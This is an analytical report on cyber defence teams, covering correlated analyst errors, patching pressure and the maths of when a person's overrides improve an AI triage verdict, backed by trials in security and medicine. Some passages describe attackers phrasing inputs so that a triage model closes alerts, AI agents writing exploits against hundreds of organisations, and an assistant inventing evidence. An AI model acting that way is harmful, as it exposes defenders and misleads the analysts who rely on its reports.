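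Suppose 300 companies use the same defensive model, attackers find a weakness in it, and the developer takes two days to fix it. That makes 600 company-days of exposure. If the companies are instead split equally between three models, each with a different weakness that a smaller team takes three days to fix, the total is 900. But if attackers find the weaknesses at different times, only 100 companies are exposed at once. One model is better if the harm depends only on the total, but three may be better if the companies are hospitals that can take each other's patients, because then it matters that most of them keep working.

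The argument about repair is probably weaker for AI models than for ordinary software. A programmer can often remove a fault by changing a few lines of code, but when researchers tried to repair the Go program KataGo, newly trained attackers could still beat it.

Diversity also helps with some jobs more than others. Suppose three AI defenders each do their part correctly 90% of the time. If they are copies that always fail together, all three succeed 90% of the time. If they fail independently, all three succeed only 73% of the time, but at least one succeeds 99.9% of the time. Different models are therefore better for watching a network, where one good alert can be enough. Copies may be better for a response that needs every defender to act correctly, because an attacker facing three different models would only need to fool the weakest.

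In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) recommend combining a monoculture with automated diversity, in which software varies each copy, as with the random memory layouts described earlier. The closest equivalent for AI defenders might be to give each copy of a model different instructions, but this may not be enough. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, the improvement depended far more on which models they combined than on how they prompted them.

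## How human groups perform in defence

A shared coin can stop an intruder from predicting what a group will do, but it doesn't ensure that the group decides well. In the search game, the defenders had no evidence about which server the intruder was on. Real analysts usually have some, and a manager who puts several of them on one problem hopes they will judge it better together than the best of them would alone.

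### What extra opinions are worth

Suppose n analysts each estimate when an intruder first got in, and the team takes the average. Each analyst's error has variance σ², and r is the correlation between any two analysts' errors. The variance of the team's error is then

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

If the errors were unrelated, r would be 0 and the variance would be σ² ÷ n. Comparing the two expressions gives the number of independent judges who would be as accurate as the team:

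effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

| Analysts | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.6 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.98 | 1.998 |

As the team grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. At r = 0.2, even a very large group is worth about five independent judges. (The 0.2 is an illustration, not a measured value for security analysts.)

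The limit exists because the analysts share part of each error. They may all be reading a log from a machine whose clock is wrong, or have taken the same training course. Averaging cancels the errors peculiar to each person but not the part they share. If each analyst is typically 10 hours out, the average of 50 analysts with unrelated errors would be about 1.4 hours out, but with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors it would be 4.6 hours out. Two analysts whose errors are unrelated because they use different evidence would do slightly better than a thousand whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

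The formula also assumes that all members are equally accurate. Suppose an expert's estimate is typically off by 2 hours and four novices' estimates are each off by 10, with unrelated errors. The plain average of all five is typically off by about 4 hours, twice the expert's error. If the team knows how accurate each member is and weights the estimates accordingly, the error falls to about 1.9 hours, so the novices add very little.

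Finding a flaw is different because only one person needs to succeed. If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of finding it, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. The ten professionals who searched a university network, for example, found far more flaws together than any one of them did.

### Process loss

Psychologists use the term process loss for the gap between what a group's members could achieve and what they do achieve together. Some of this gap comes from duplicated work. If eight analysts each pick one of eight leads at random, they cover only about five on average. A sign-up list prevents this, but somebody has to keep it current.

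Human groups also lose time waiting for approval. If five managers must approve a shutdown and each independently has an 80% chance of replying within ten minutes, all five will reply in time only 33% of the time.

These costs can make a large team slower than a small one. Suppose an investigation takes one person eight hours. One hour of that consists of steps that nobody can split up, and the team can divide the other seven. Each additional person also adds three minutes of briefing and discussion. In minutes, the investigation takes

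60 + 420/n + 3(n − 1)

A group of twelve is fastest, at 128 minutes, while a group of 50 takes 215. Even the group of twelve would be too slow for the defender in the earlier example who had 78 minutes left.

### When each analyst knows one piece

A group can also fail to use facts that its members already have. Suppose three analysts watch different parts of a network and each notices one odd event, such as a new administrator account. Each event is five times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm. Given the earlier odds of 1 to 101, one event raises the chance of an attack to only 4.7%. If the events provide independent evidence, all three raise it to 55%. That is enough evidence to act on, but the team can use it only if all three analysts report what they saw.

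People often don't. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus described the problem in 1985: groups spend most of their time discussing what most members already know. Rajivan (2014), in *Information Pooling Bias in Collaborative Cyber Forensics*, tested whether this happens in security work. The experiment used 30 teams of three people from around a university campus, who first learned the basics of computer attacks. Each person then received eight reports:

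- Four described attacks that at least one teammate also had a report about.
- Two were pieces of larger attacks. There were two of these larger attacks, and each team member had one of the three pieces of each.
- Two were unrelated to anything else.

The teammates read their reports for 10 minutes, discussed them for 25 and then listed the attacks they had found. Experimenters logged each mention of a report. In the first discussion, 63% of mentions were of shared reports and 16% were of the pieces that only one person had.

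Some of this imbalance came from the design, since 12 of the team's 24 reports were shared and six were unique pieces. If the teams had mentioned every report equally often, the figures would have been 50% and 25%, but they mentioned each shared report about twice as often as each unique piece. Rajivan and Nancy Cooke's journal version, *Information Pooling Bias in Collaborative Security Incident Correlation* (2018), gives the overall imbalance as three to one.

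For a second discussion, Rajivan gave ten teams the same slides as before, another ten a wiki, and another ten a purpose-built display. The display showed each report as a card, drew lines between related cards and greyed out cards the team had already discussed at length.

| Tool | Mentions of shared reports | Mentions of unique pieces | Unique pieces detected, out of six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
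| Slides | 63% | 19% | 1.8 |
| Wiki | 67% | 17% | 0.8 |
| Purpose-built display | 50% | 30% | 3.7 |

The wiki didn't help, even though it let team members look up each other's reports. The display brought the discussion close to an even split, and teams detected roughly twice as many unique pieces with it as with slides. But Rajivan had drawn the lines between cards by hand to fit the scenario, which gave teams part of the answer, whereas a real tool would have to find those links itself.

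The participants weren't analysts. Professionals might know to ask about odd events, but they may also have reasons to keep quiet that the participants lacked. Rajivan notes that employers often reward analysts for the attacks they personally detect, so an analyst may lose a bonus by sharing a clue.

In an earlier experiment that Rajivan describes, people working as a team did better than a loose group on new and difficult alerts, but Rajivan concluded that collaborating on every alert could hurt performance. In a related simulation, small teams whose members had different skills did better than large teams, though the simulated analysts only followed rules set by the programmer.

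### Student contests and Locked Shields

In the Mid-Atlantic Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams run a fictional company's network while a red team attacks it. Norbou Buchler of the US Army Research Laboratory and colleagues gave students in the 2016 contest badges that sensed when two people were face to face. The laboratory's press release, *Cybersecurity teams that don't interact much perform best* (2018), reports that teams with less face-to-face contact were usually more successful. Buchler says this is because good teams have divided up the work and already know what to do.

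Buchler and colleagues report mixed results in *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* (2018). Teams with less face-to-face contact did better at keeping services running and reporting incidents, but those with more contact scored better on urgent tasks set by the competition's fictional company. Teams with a directive leader wrote better incident reports, while teams that decided by consensus did better on the urgent tasks.

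These are correlations. A team in trouble has more reason to gather round one screen and talk, so the talking could as easily be a result of poor performance as a cause of it.

Buchler and colleagues also studied the 2017 contest, in which eight teams of eight students competed over two days. Teams whose members covered more roles kept services running better, and teams with more years of experience reported incidents better. But collaboration, experience and the number of roles didn't reliably predict how well a team resisted the red team, the score closest to containing an attacker. With only eight teams, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Observers' ratings of leadership also overlapped so much with their ratings of communication that the researchers left leadership out of the main analysis.

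Locked Shields, an exercise organised by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, has involved more than 2,000 experts and 5,000 virtual systems. According to Tallinn University of Technology (2024), all the defending teams start from identical conditions and may not disconnect their systems from the network. The red team can use any type of attack but follows a prewritten campaign plan with timed objectives.

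*Sweden-Iceland joint team emerges on top of Locked Shields 2023*, an article by the exercise's organisers, NATO CCDCOE, says that effective teams combine the work of strategic decision-makers and technicians. This fits the earlier point that response affects people outside the security team, but it is the organisers' impression, not a controlled result. The rules also limit what the exercise can test. Having the red team follow a fixed plan lets the organisers compare teams fairly, but it also keeps the red team from taking full advantage of a defender's habits. And since the defending teams can't disconnect anything, the exercise doesn't test the decision whether to disconnect systems, which is one of the most important in a real intrusion.

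These contests show which teams did better, but not whether working as a team helped, because none of them compared a team with its best member working alone.

### Fifty thousand people against Kasparov

In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against "the World", more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who voted on each move. Four young players recommended moves, and anyone could discuss them on a forum. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

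The World played well partly because it was organised. One of the four advisers, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, kept a shared record of possible continuations and added ideas and objections from the forum. The World's tenth move had never been played in a recorded game. Krush had found it, analysed it and persuaded a second adviser to recommend it. The voters then followed Krush's recommendation on every move until the 50th.

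The World had far fewer than 50,000 independent judges, because most voters followed one adviser and so tended to make the same mistakes. On move 54 they followed Krush's advice and made a mistake that gave Kasparov a forced win, although another adviser had recommended a move that would have held the draw. The World also suffered from process loss. On move 58, an email mix-up delayed Krush's recommendation and a weaker move won the vote by 49% to 44%, though later analysis showed that the position was already lost.

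Kasparov's game against the World doesn't show that a crowd is better than its best member, because Krush didn't play the same game alone. It also doesn't measure unaided human judgement, because many of the World's players used chess programs. The World played well even though its plans weren't secret. Kasparov admitted afterwards that he had been reading its forum.

For cyber defence, the biggest difference is time. The World had 18 hours to discuss and vote on each move, longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to solve all of Zero Energy.

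### Warning other organisations

Attackers often use the same method on many organisations, so one victim can help protect the others by sharing details such as the attacker's network addresses and the flaw they exploited. This helps only organisations that can act on the warning before the attacker reaches them.

An attack on print-management servers in 2026 shows how short that time can be. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, retell the case from an account by the security company GreyNoise:

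| When | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| About 27 August | Two flaws in the server software become public |
| 31 August | One operator sets a few hundred AI agents to work. They build a test lab, write exploits and break into a first victim, all in under 4 hours |
| The next morning | The main campaign begins, and 11 organisations fall in 26 seconds |
| GreyNoise's final count | 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools |

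A warning sent after the main campaign began could have helped some of the other 384 organisations, but not the first 11. The best opportunity to warn those 11 was the night before. The first victim would have had to notice the break-in, work out how it happened and tell the others, who would then have had to act before morning. By comparison, Hugging Face, which had its own security team and AI tools, took 46 hours to stop its intruders.

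Installing a fix as soon as the flaws became public would have been more reliable. But if a fix was available from the first day, an organisation with a two-week target for installing updates could still have been ten days from installing it when the agents started work. According to the survey that Murphy and Stone cite, most UK businesses don't have a two-week policy.

Before a flaw becomes public, organisations try to protect each other through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds the flaw tells the software's maker privately, and both keep quiet until a fix is ready. This embargo gets harder to maintain as more people learn about the flaw. If 50 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 39%.

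AI makes smaller leaks about software flaws dangerous. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a writer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw. The writer could have used it well before the public fix. In October, two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites use, leaked early. Ezra and Zhang report that attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix and four days before the official disclosure.

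Publishing a fix protects those who install it promptly but increases the danger for everyone else, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI framework that does this automatically.

### Whether patching is keeping pace

Software makers are fixing large numbers of flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the developers of the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) fixed more than a thousand in one month. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that over 100,000 flaws had been made public in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release.

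Organisations seem to be falling behind in installing fixes. The NCSC says that even state-linked attackers often get in through flaws that already have a fix. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, which few other organisations could afford to do. These are signs of strain, but they don't measure how long a typical organisation takes to install a fix.

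A modest increase in the number of fixes can overwhelm a team. An organisation that can test and install 100 fixes a month keeps up if it receives 80. If the number doubles to 160, the backlog grows by 60 a month and reaches 360 after half a year. The damage then depends on which fixes the organisation leaves until last, so its staff's judgement about their own systems matters more as the backlog grows.

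Installing fixes faster can cause more outages. If one fix in 500 breaks something important, installing 50 a month will cause an outage about every ten months, and installing 500 a month will cause one about every month. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies within about a week. Hendrix and Faler think this suggests that the rush to patch is breaking things, though outages can have many other causes.

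The large number of newly found flaws had not led to a matching rise in exploitation by early November, according to Martin. This may be because attackers can still get in through familiar weaknesses and don't yet need new ones. Many of the flaws made public in 2026 had also existed long before anyone reported them, so the high count is partly good news. But disclosure puts an organisation at risk if it hasn't installed the fix by the time attackers have an exploit.

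### From one expert to a whole sector

As a group grows, its creativity holds up better than its judgement or speed. Only one person needs to have a good idea, and a larger group has more people who might. If the others recognise that the idea is good, they can all use it, as the World did with Krush's tenth move. Across a sector, one programmer's fix can protect every organisation that installs it.

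A team can judge better than its best member if its members have different evidence and share it, but most of the gain comes from the first few people. If the correlation between analysts' errors is 0.2, ten analysts are equivalent to about 3.6 independent judges, and adding more can never raise that above five. Organisations can also share some judgements easily, such as a warning that a flaw is serious. But another company's experts can't say whether the payroll server can be taken offline tonight, so each organisation still needs somebody who knows its systems.

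Working in groups mostly doesn't make human defenders faster. A team can search 400 machines faster than one person can, but it usually takes longer to decide what to do about what it finds. Delays add up across a sector, because one organisation has to detect the attack and explain it before the others can test and install a defence. If 90% of 10,000 organisations install it in time, 1,000 are still exposed, and an automated attacker can try them all.

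A team's better judgement may not make up for its slower decisions. Suppose one expert makes the right call in 70% of intrusions and acts in time in 90% of them, while a team makes the right call in 85% but acts in time in only 60%. If being right and being on time are independent, the expert contains 63% of intrusions and the team contains 51%. The team would have to act in time in more than 74% of intrusions to do better than the expert. For urgent decisions that one person can carry out, a company may therefore do better to let the expert on duty act and have the team review the decision afterwards.

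## Teams of people and AI systems

Adding analysts to a team helps less and less if they tend to make the same mistakes. An AI system may be a better addition because it works faster and may make different mistakes. But the team has to decide which judgement to follow when the analysts and the AI system disagree. In the simplest arrangement, the AI system gives a yes-or-no verdict on each alert and a person can override it.

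### When an override helps

Suppose the machine is right with probability m, and the person overrides it with probability a when it is wrong and b when it is right. With only two possible verdicts, overriding a wrong one makes it right and overriding a right one makes it wrong. The team is therefore right with probability

m(1 − b) + (1 − m)a

This is higher than m only if (1 − m)a is greater than mb, which rearranges to

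a/b > m ÷ (1 − m)

In other words, the team gains only if more than half of the overrides are correct. The condition gets much stricter as the machine improves:

| Machine's accuracy | a/b must exceed | Right verdicts that a person who catches 60% of errors can afford to override |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 15% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% |

Complementarity also requires the team to beat the person working alone. That follows automatically if the machine is the more accurate of the two.

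As a machine becomes more accurate, a person checking its verdicts has fewer errors to correct and more chances to overturn a correct verdict by mistake. The remaining errors may also be the ones that people find hardest to see. Even a checker who makes no mistakes spends more time per correction as the machine improves. If a machine is right 99% of the time and a person spends five minutes checking each of its 10,000 verdicts, the checking takes 833 hours and can correct at most 100 errors, which is more than eight hours per correction.

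The check may still be worthwhile if some errors cost far more than others. Suppose all 100 errors are missed attacks, and the person catches half of them but also overrides 2% of the correct verdicts. The result is 50 good overrides and 198 bad ones, so accuracy falls from 99% to 97.5%. But if each bad override wastes £50 and each missed attack costs £10,000, the person adds £9,900 in wasted work and prevents £500,000 in damage.

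Average accuracy is also a poor guide when an attacker can choose the cases. If an attacker finds wording that gets the model to close an alert, the model will be wrong nearly every time the attacker uses it, and a person who notices even occasionally will help. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations about the risks of language models. The paper leaves attacks on the model itself off its list of risks, but participants kept bringing them up. A person protects against such attacks only by looking at the original evidence, since the attacker's words may also have affected the model's summary.

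Some of the practitioners also wanted a person to be answerable for mistakes. One head of security doubted that a customer whose files criminals had encrypted would accept an AI error as the explanation. But making an analyst answerable does not improve the AI's verdicts if the analyst has no time to check them.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

The best test of the override condition in security comes from Microsoft, which sells the product it tested. Employees of large companies report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. Microsoft's agent classifies each reported email as malicious or harmless and explains why.

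*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups. The first worked without AI. The second saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had called malicious at the front of the queue. The third got the emails in the same order but didn't know an agent had sorted them. Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent had made no errors on the original emails, so Bono planted two errors in each queue by giving one malicious and one harmless email the wrong verdict and a plausible reason for it.

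With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Their verdicts were also 77% more accurate as measured by F1, which combines the share of flagged emails that are malicious with the share of malicious emails that get flagged.

Bono calculated both figures by assuming that the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless and analysts see only the rest. The analysts actually judged the whole queue. He attributes 83% of the gain in speed to the shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. If the agent is less accurate and a fifth of the emails are malicious, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

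The 77% figure is relative to unaided analysts. The agent helped them a great deal, but the team scored lower than the agent would have alone. On the original emails, the team scored 0.93 and the agent alone would have scored a perfect 1. In Bono's scenario with a less accurate agent, the team scored 0.77 and the agent alone would have scored 0.80.

Bono's figures also give the override rates for analysts who saw the verdicts:

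| Agent's verdict | How often it is right | Analysts override it when wrong (a) | Analysts override it when right (b) | a/b | a/b needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 80% | 46% | 12% | 3.8 | 4 |
| Harmless | 95% | 54% | 14% | 3.9 | 19 |

For the "malicious" verdicts, the analysts' ratio is too close to the threshold to show whether their review helped. Each of the 56 analysts saw only one planted error of this kind, so the 46% could easily be 13 percentage points too high or too low. Reviewing the "harmless" verdicts would clearly lower accuracy, from 95% to about 84%, which supports Bono's recommendation to let the agent close those emails itself.

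However, that recommendation depends on how harmful a missed phishing email is. At these override rates, and ignoring the analysts' time, reviewing the emails marked "harmless" is worthwhile if missing a malicious email is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. The trial's scoring system treated a miss as four times as bad, but the ratio could be much higher in a company where one stolen password can give an intruder a foothold.

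### Doctors who could overrule a machine

Medicine offers more data on the same question. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a general version of the override condition and examined seven studies in which doctors recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. Their published counts give these results:

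| What doctors judged | Machine alone | Doctors alone | Team | a/b | a/b needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee scans | 80% | 76% | 77% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart traces | 70% | 59% | 66% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 83% | 73% | 78% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 81% | 78% | 80% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 80% | 83% | 84% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
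| Growths in the bowel | 73% | 77% | 80% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 88% | 7.7 | 3.5 |

In the last three studies, where the doctors were slightly better than the machine, the team did better than either alone. In the other four, the machine was better, and the doctors' overrides made its answers worse.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and warn that a strong machine can lead people to stop correcting it. But their counts suggest that doctors in the four unsuccessful studies lost much more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. The doctors wrongly stuck to their own answer 1,339 times and wrongly switched to the machine's answer 169 times.

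The studies are a rough guide to security work, because doctors reading scans don't face an opponent trying to fool them. Five of the seven also used a simulated AI system. The two that used a real system, one on spinal X-rays and one on growths in the bowel, both produced complementarity, but two studies are too few to show that real systems work better.

### Results from hundreds of experiments

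Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues published the best-known review of human-machine teams in 2024. It covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, teams did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that teams tended to lose on decisions and gain on creating content, and that the average loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

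The researchers' next review doesn't support the idea that newer AI makes better teammates, which that last finding might have suggested. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average team ahead of about 70% of people working without AI. But only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI working alone.

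The researchers identified the better member of each team only after seeing the results. A company that doesn't know in advance whether its analysts or its AI will do better might still reasonably choose a team, even if the team falls short of its better member. The size of that shortfall is also uncertain, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the experiments whose results were furthest from the rest. AI agents carried out nearly all of the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

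Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, but it fits the override condition, because a person doing a separate part of the task isn't overriding the AI's right answers.

### What analysts use AI for

In practice, many analysts divide the work this way. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. The analysts mostly asked what an unfamiliar command did or how to word a message, usually in exchanges of one to three questions. They seldom asked for a verdict. This may reflect restrictions as much as the analysts' preferences, because the model had no access to eSentire's internal systems and the analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data. Most of the questions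 also came from a few enthusiasts. The study didn't test whether using the model improved the analysts' work.

In a Google study, *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) had 18 of the company's analysts work with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries written by Gemini 1.5 Flash alone left out important details in 35% of comparisons and got facts wrong in 42%. Analysts preferred the human version 61% of the time. When analysts edited the model's draft, reviewers preferred the result to the original human summary 77% of the time and preferred the human summary 11% of the time.

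This looks like complementarity, and it fits the 2024 finding that teams gain when creating content. But some of the improvement may have come from the experiment itself. Analysts wrote the original summaries during ordinary work in 2022 and 2023, perhaps in a hurry, while those who edited the drafts knew researchers were studying their summaries. The model is also several generations old, so a current one might need much less editing.

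People who aren't experts may benefit from AI in a different way. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, asked 34 people to identify phishing emails and 24 to identify intrusions in network data, both alone and with a language model's help. The model helped people avoid false alarms in the phishing task and miss fewer attacks in the intrusion task. But each person judged only six emails or four samples of network data, and everyone in the intrusion task worked alone first, so practice could explain part of their improvement. Participants also tended to accept the model's answer if it sounded sure, whether or not it was correct.

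*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of people and an AI system working as a team. Two researchers spent 14 months as analysts in a university's security operations center (SOC) and built an AI assistant that investigates an alert and drafts a report. It can read the SOC's systems but can't change anything. In the last four of those months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts. They kept at least part of its text in 91% of their reports, but accepted its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%.

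The disagreements show that the analysts had context the assistant lacked. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 were the same alert, about a service that makes a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. That would be suspicious on a company network, but university students often do it. An analyst could have added this to the assistant's instructions in one sentence. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes going further and treating the AI as an apprentice that learns from each correction. If that works, analysts should need to make fewer corrections over time.

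Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its three main users 30–50% of their time, but the comparison relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long alerts took without it. The analysts also chose which alerts to give it. Nobody independently established which alerts were real attacks, so the study can't show whether the overrides were right.

### Three ways to divide the work

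In the first arrangement, AI sorts the alerts and people review the ones it passes on. This saves the most time in a security operations center where nearly all alerts are false, but both the AI and the analysts can miss real attacks. In Bono's scenario with a less accurate agent, the agent passes on 80% of the malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, so the team catches about 70%.

Sorting verdicts for human review works much better if the machine can flag its doubtful ones. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time overall. It flags 20% of its verdicts as doubtful, and 62% of those are right, compared with 97% of the rest. The person overrides 60% of wrong verdicts and 15% of right ones, a ratio of 4. Checking raises accuracy only if this ratio is higher than the ratio of right to wrong verdicts among those checked. If the person checks every verdict, the ratio needed is 9,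 and the team's accuracy falls to 82.5%. If the person checks only the doubtful verdicts, the ratio needed is about 1.6, and accuracy rises to 92.7%.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment with AI advisers that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence matched whether they were correct. When the match was closer, people were more likely to do better than both the AI and their own unaided judgement.

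In the second arrangement, people set limits and AI acts within them, for example by applying the NCSC's tests to each type of action in advance. This is the fastest of the three arrangements because nobody has to wait for approval during an attack. One company in the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, which has more than 150,000 employees, already uses a model to handle alerts about an account that logs in from two distant places too quickly for anyone to have travelled between them. An analyst elsewhere said, "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", but another considered any automated action too dangerous.

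Few organisations seem to let AI handle security work alone. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from online security forums up to September 2025. Posters mostly described AI that gave advice. Some used it to sort alerts with a person supervising, and very few let it act alone from start to finish. The posts are self-selected. They also predate the current models, so practice may have changed.

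The trials described above tested people reviewing verdicts one by one, so they do not measure how well people set limits. A badly chosen limit causes a mistake every time it applies, not just once like a misjudged alert. But a person can take weeks to choose a limit and can test it on old alerts first.

In the third arrangement, the person and the machine each judge the alert without seeing the other's answer. Suppose 200 of 2,000 alerts are real and the two make unrelated mistakes:

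| Who has to flag an alert | Real attacks caught, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 1,800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine | 180 | 90 |
| The person | 160 | 180 |
| Either one | 196 | 261 |
| Both | 144 | 9 |

When a person and an AI system judge each alert independently, a company can choose how to combine their judgments to suit the decision. It might investigate if either one flags an alert but shut down an important server only if both do. Both rules help less if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) analyses how this correlation limits a team's accuracy. Independent judging saves no human time because the person still has to examine every alert. It therefore suits a few important decisions better than a queue of 10,000 alerts.

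### Over-reliance

People who can override an AI system may stop trying to. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result: people follow bad advice, or they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

In Microsoft's trial, when the agent wrongly labeled a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those who worked without AI. Analysts were misled much less when the agent wrongly labeled a harmless email malicious. In that case, 54% agreed with it, and 48% of the unaided analysts made the same mistake, a difference that could be due to chance. Analysts seem to have become less careful when the agent labeled an email harmless, which would help an attacker.

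The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people could correct an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

In the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, practitioners rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, ahead of false information from the model. They blamed time pressure, tiredness, inexperience and habit. One SOC manager said people find that the model works well and "skip the review, because it's easier". Most participants wanted models to err towards false alarms and people to make the final check. That would reduce missed attacks at first, but it would also lengthen the queue of alerts and give analysts more reason to stop believing them.

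*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which making people decide before they saw the machine's answer reduced over-reliance. But the doctors in Campagner and colleagues' seven studies all recorded their own diagnosis first, and in four of the studies they then stuck to it too often. Deciding first may therefore help analysts who accept every answer the machine gives, but make matters worse for those who already trust themselves too much.

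Explanations can backfire, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer is persuasive. They reduce over-reliance mainly when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. Banstola and colleagues made checking easier by adding screenshots of the original evidence to an AI assistant's reports. Their analysts had hardly used the assistant before then, but used it on 48% of alerts in the last four weeks. Screenshots don't prevent every mistake. In one report, the assistant invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

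A SOC can also measure the problem by planting wrong verdicts, as Bono did, and counting how many its analysts override. Counting the overrides of right verdicts too would give the SOC its own values of a and b. If eight analysts each received one planted verdict a week, the SOC would need seven weeks to match the number of each kind that one group saw in Microsoft's trial. It would also need to remove the planted verdicts before anyone acted on them.

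### Loss of skill

People who stay alert may still get worse at the job if the machine does most of it. The most widely cited evidence again comes from medicine. Doctors at four centres in Poland began using AI to help find growths during bowel examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in 1,443 examinations done without AI, 19 experienced doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

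There is less evidence from security. After a few months with the assistant in the university SOC, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That shows a strong habit, but nobody tested whether the analyst had become worse at working without it. In the experiment with non-experts, people did better alone after working with the model, so people can also learn from using AI. The effect may depend on whether they use AI to understand a problem or to avoid thinking about it.

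Loss of skill makes the override condition harder to meet, since a less skilled analyst catches fewer errors. It matters most when the machine stops working. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a mathematical model to show how a better machine can leave an organisation less prepared for this. In their example, the organisation can have a weaker or a stronger automated checker, and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice:

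| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

An organisation with the stronger checker sees little practical benefit from its staff's own ability to catch errors, so it stops paying to maintain that ability. This can be sensible if the checker fails rarely and at random. If the checker works 99% of the time, the organisation with the stronger checker detects 98.5% of errors overall, compared with 86.7% for the one with the weaker checker. But an attacker may be able to disable the checker or wait until it fails, leaving only staff who catch about a fifth of errors.

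Gan and Gan chose the assumptions behind these percentages for illustration. In their example, the staff recover much of their skill once they start practising again, but an attack that lasts hours would be over before then. Even without sabotage, a model can become unavailable when defenders need it, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to process the attack code from an intrusion into its systems.

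Other professions deal with this by requiring practice. Gan and Gan note that a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence, and takes an annual operating test. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A SOC could have each analyst work one shift a month without AI, or regularly investigate old attacks that have already been solved. The second option is safer, and it measures skill directly instead of assuming that hours worked are enough.

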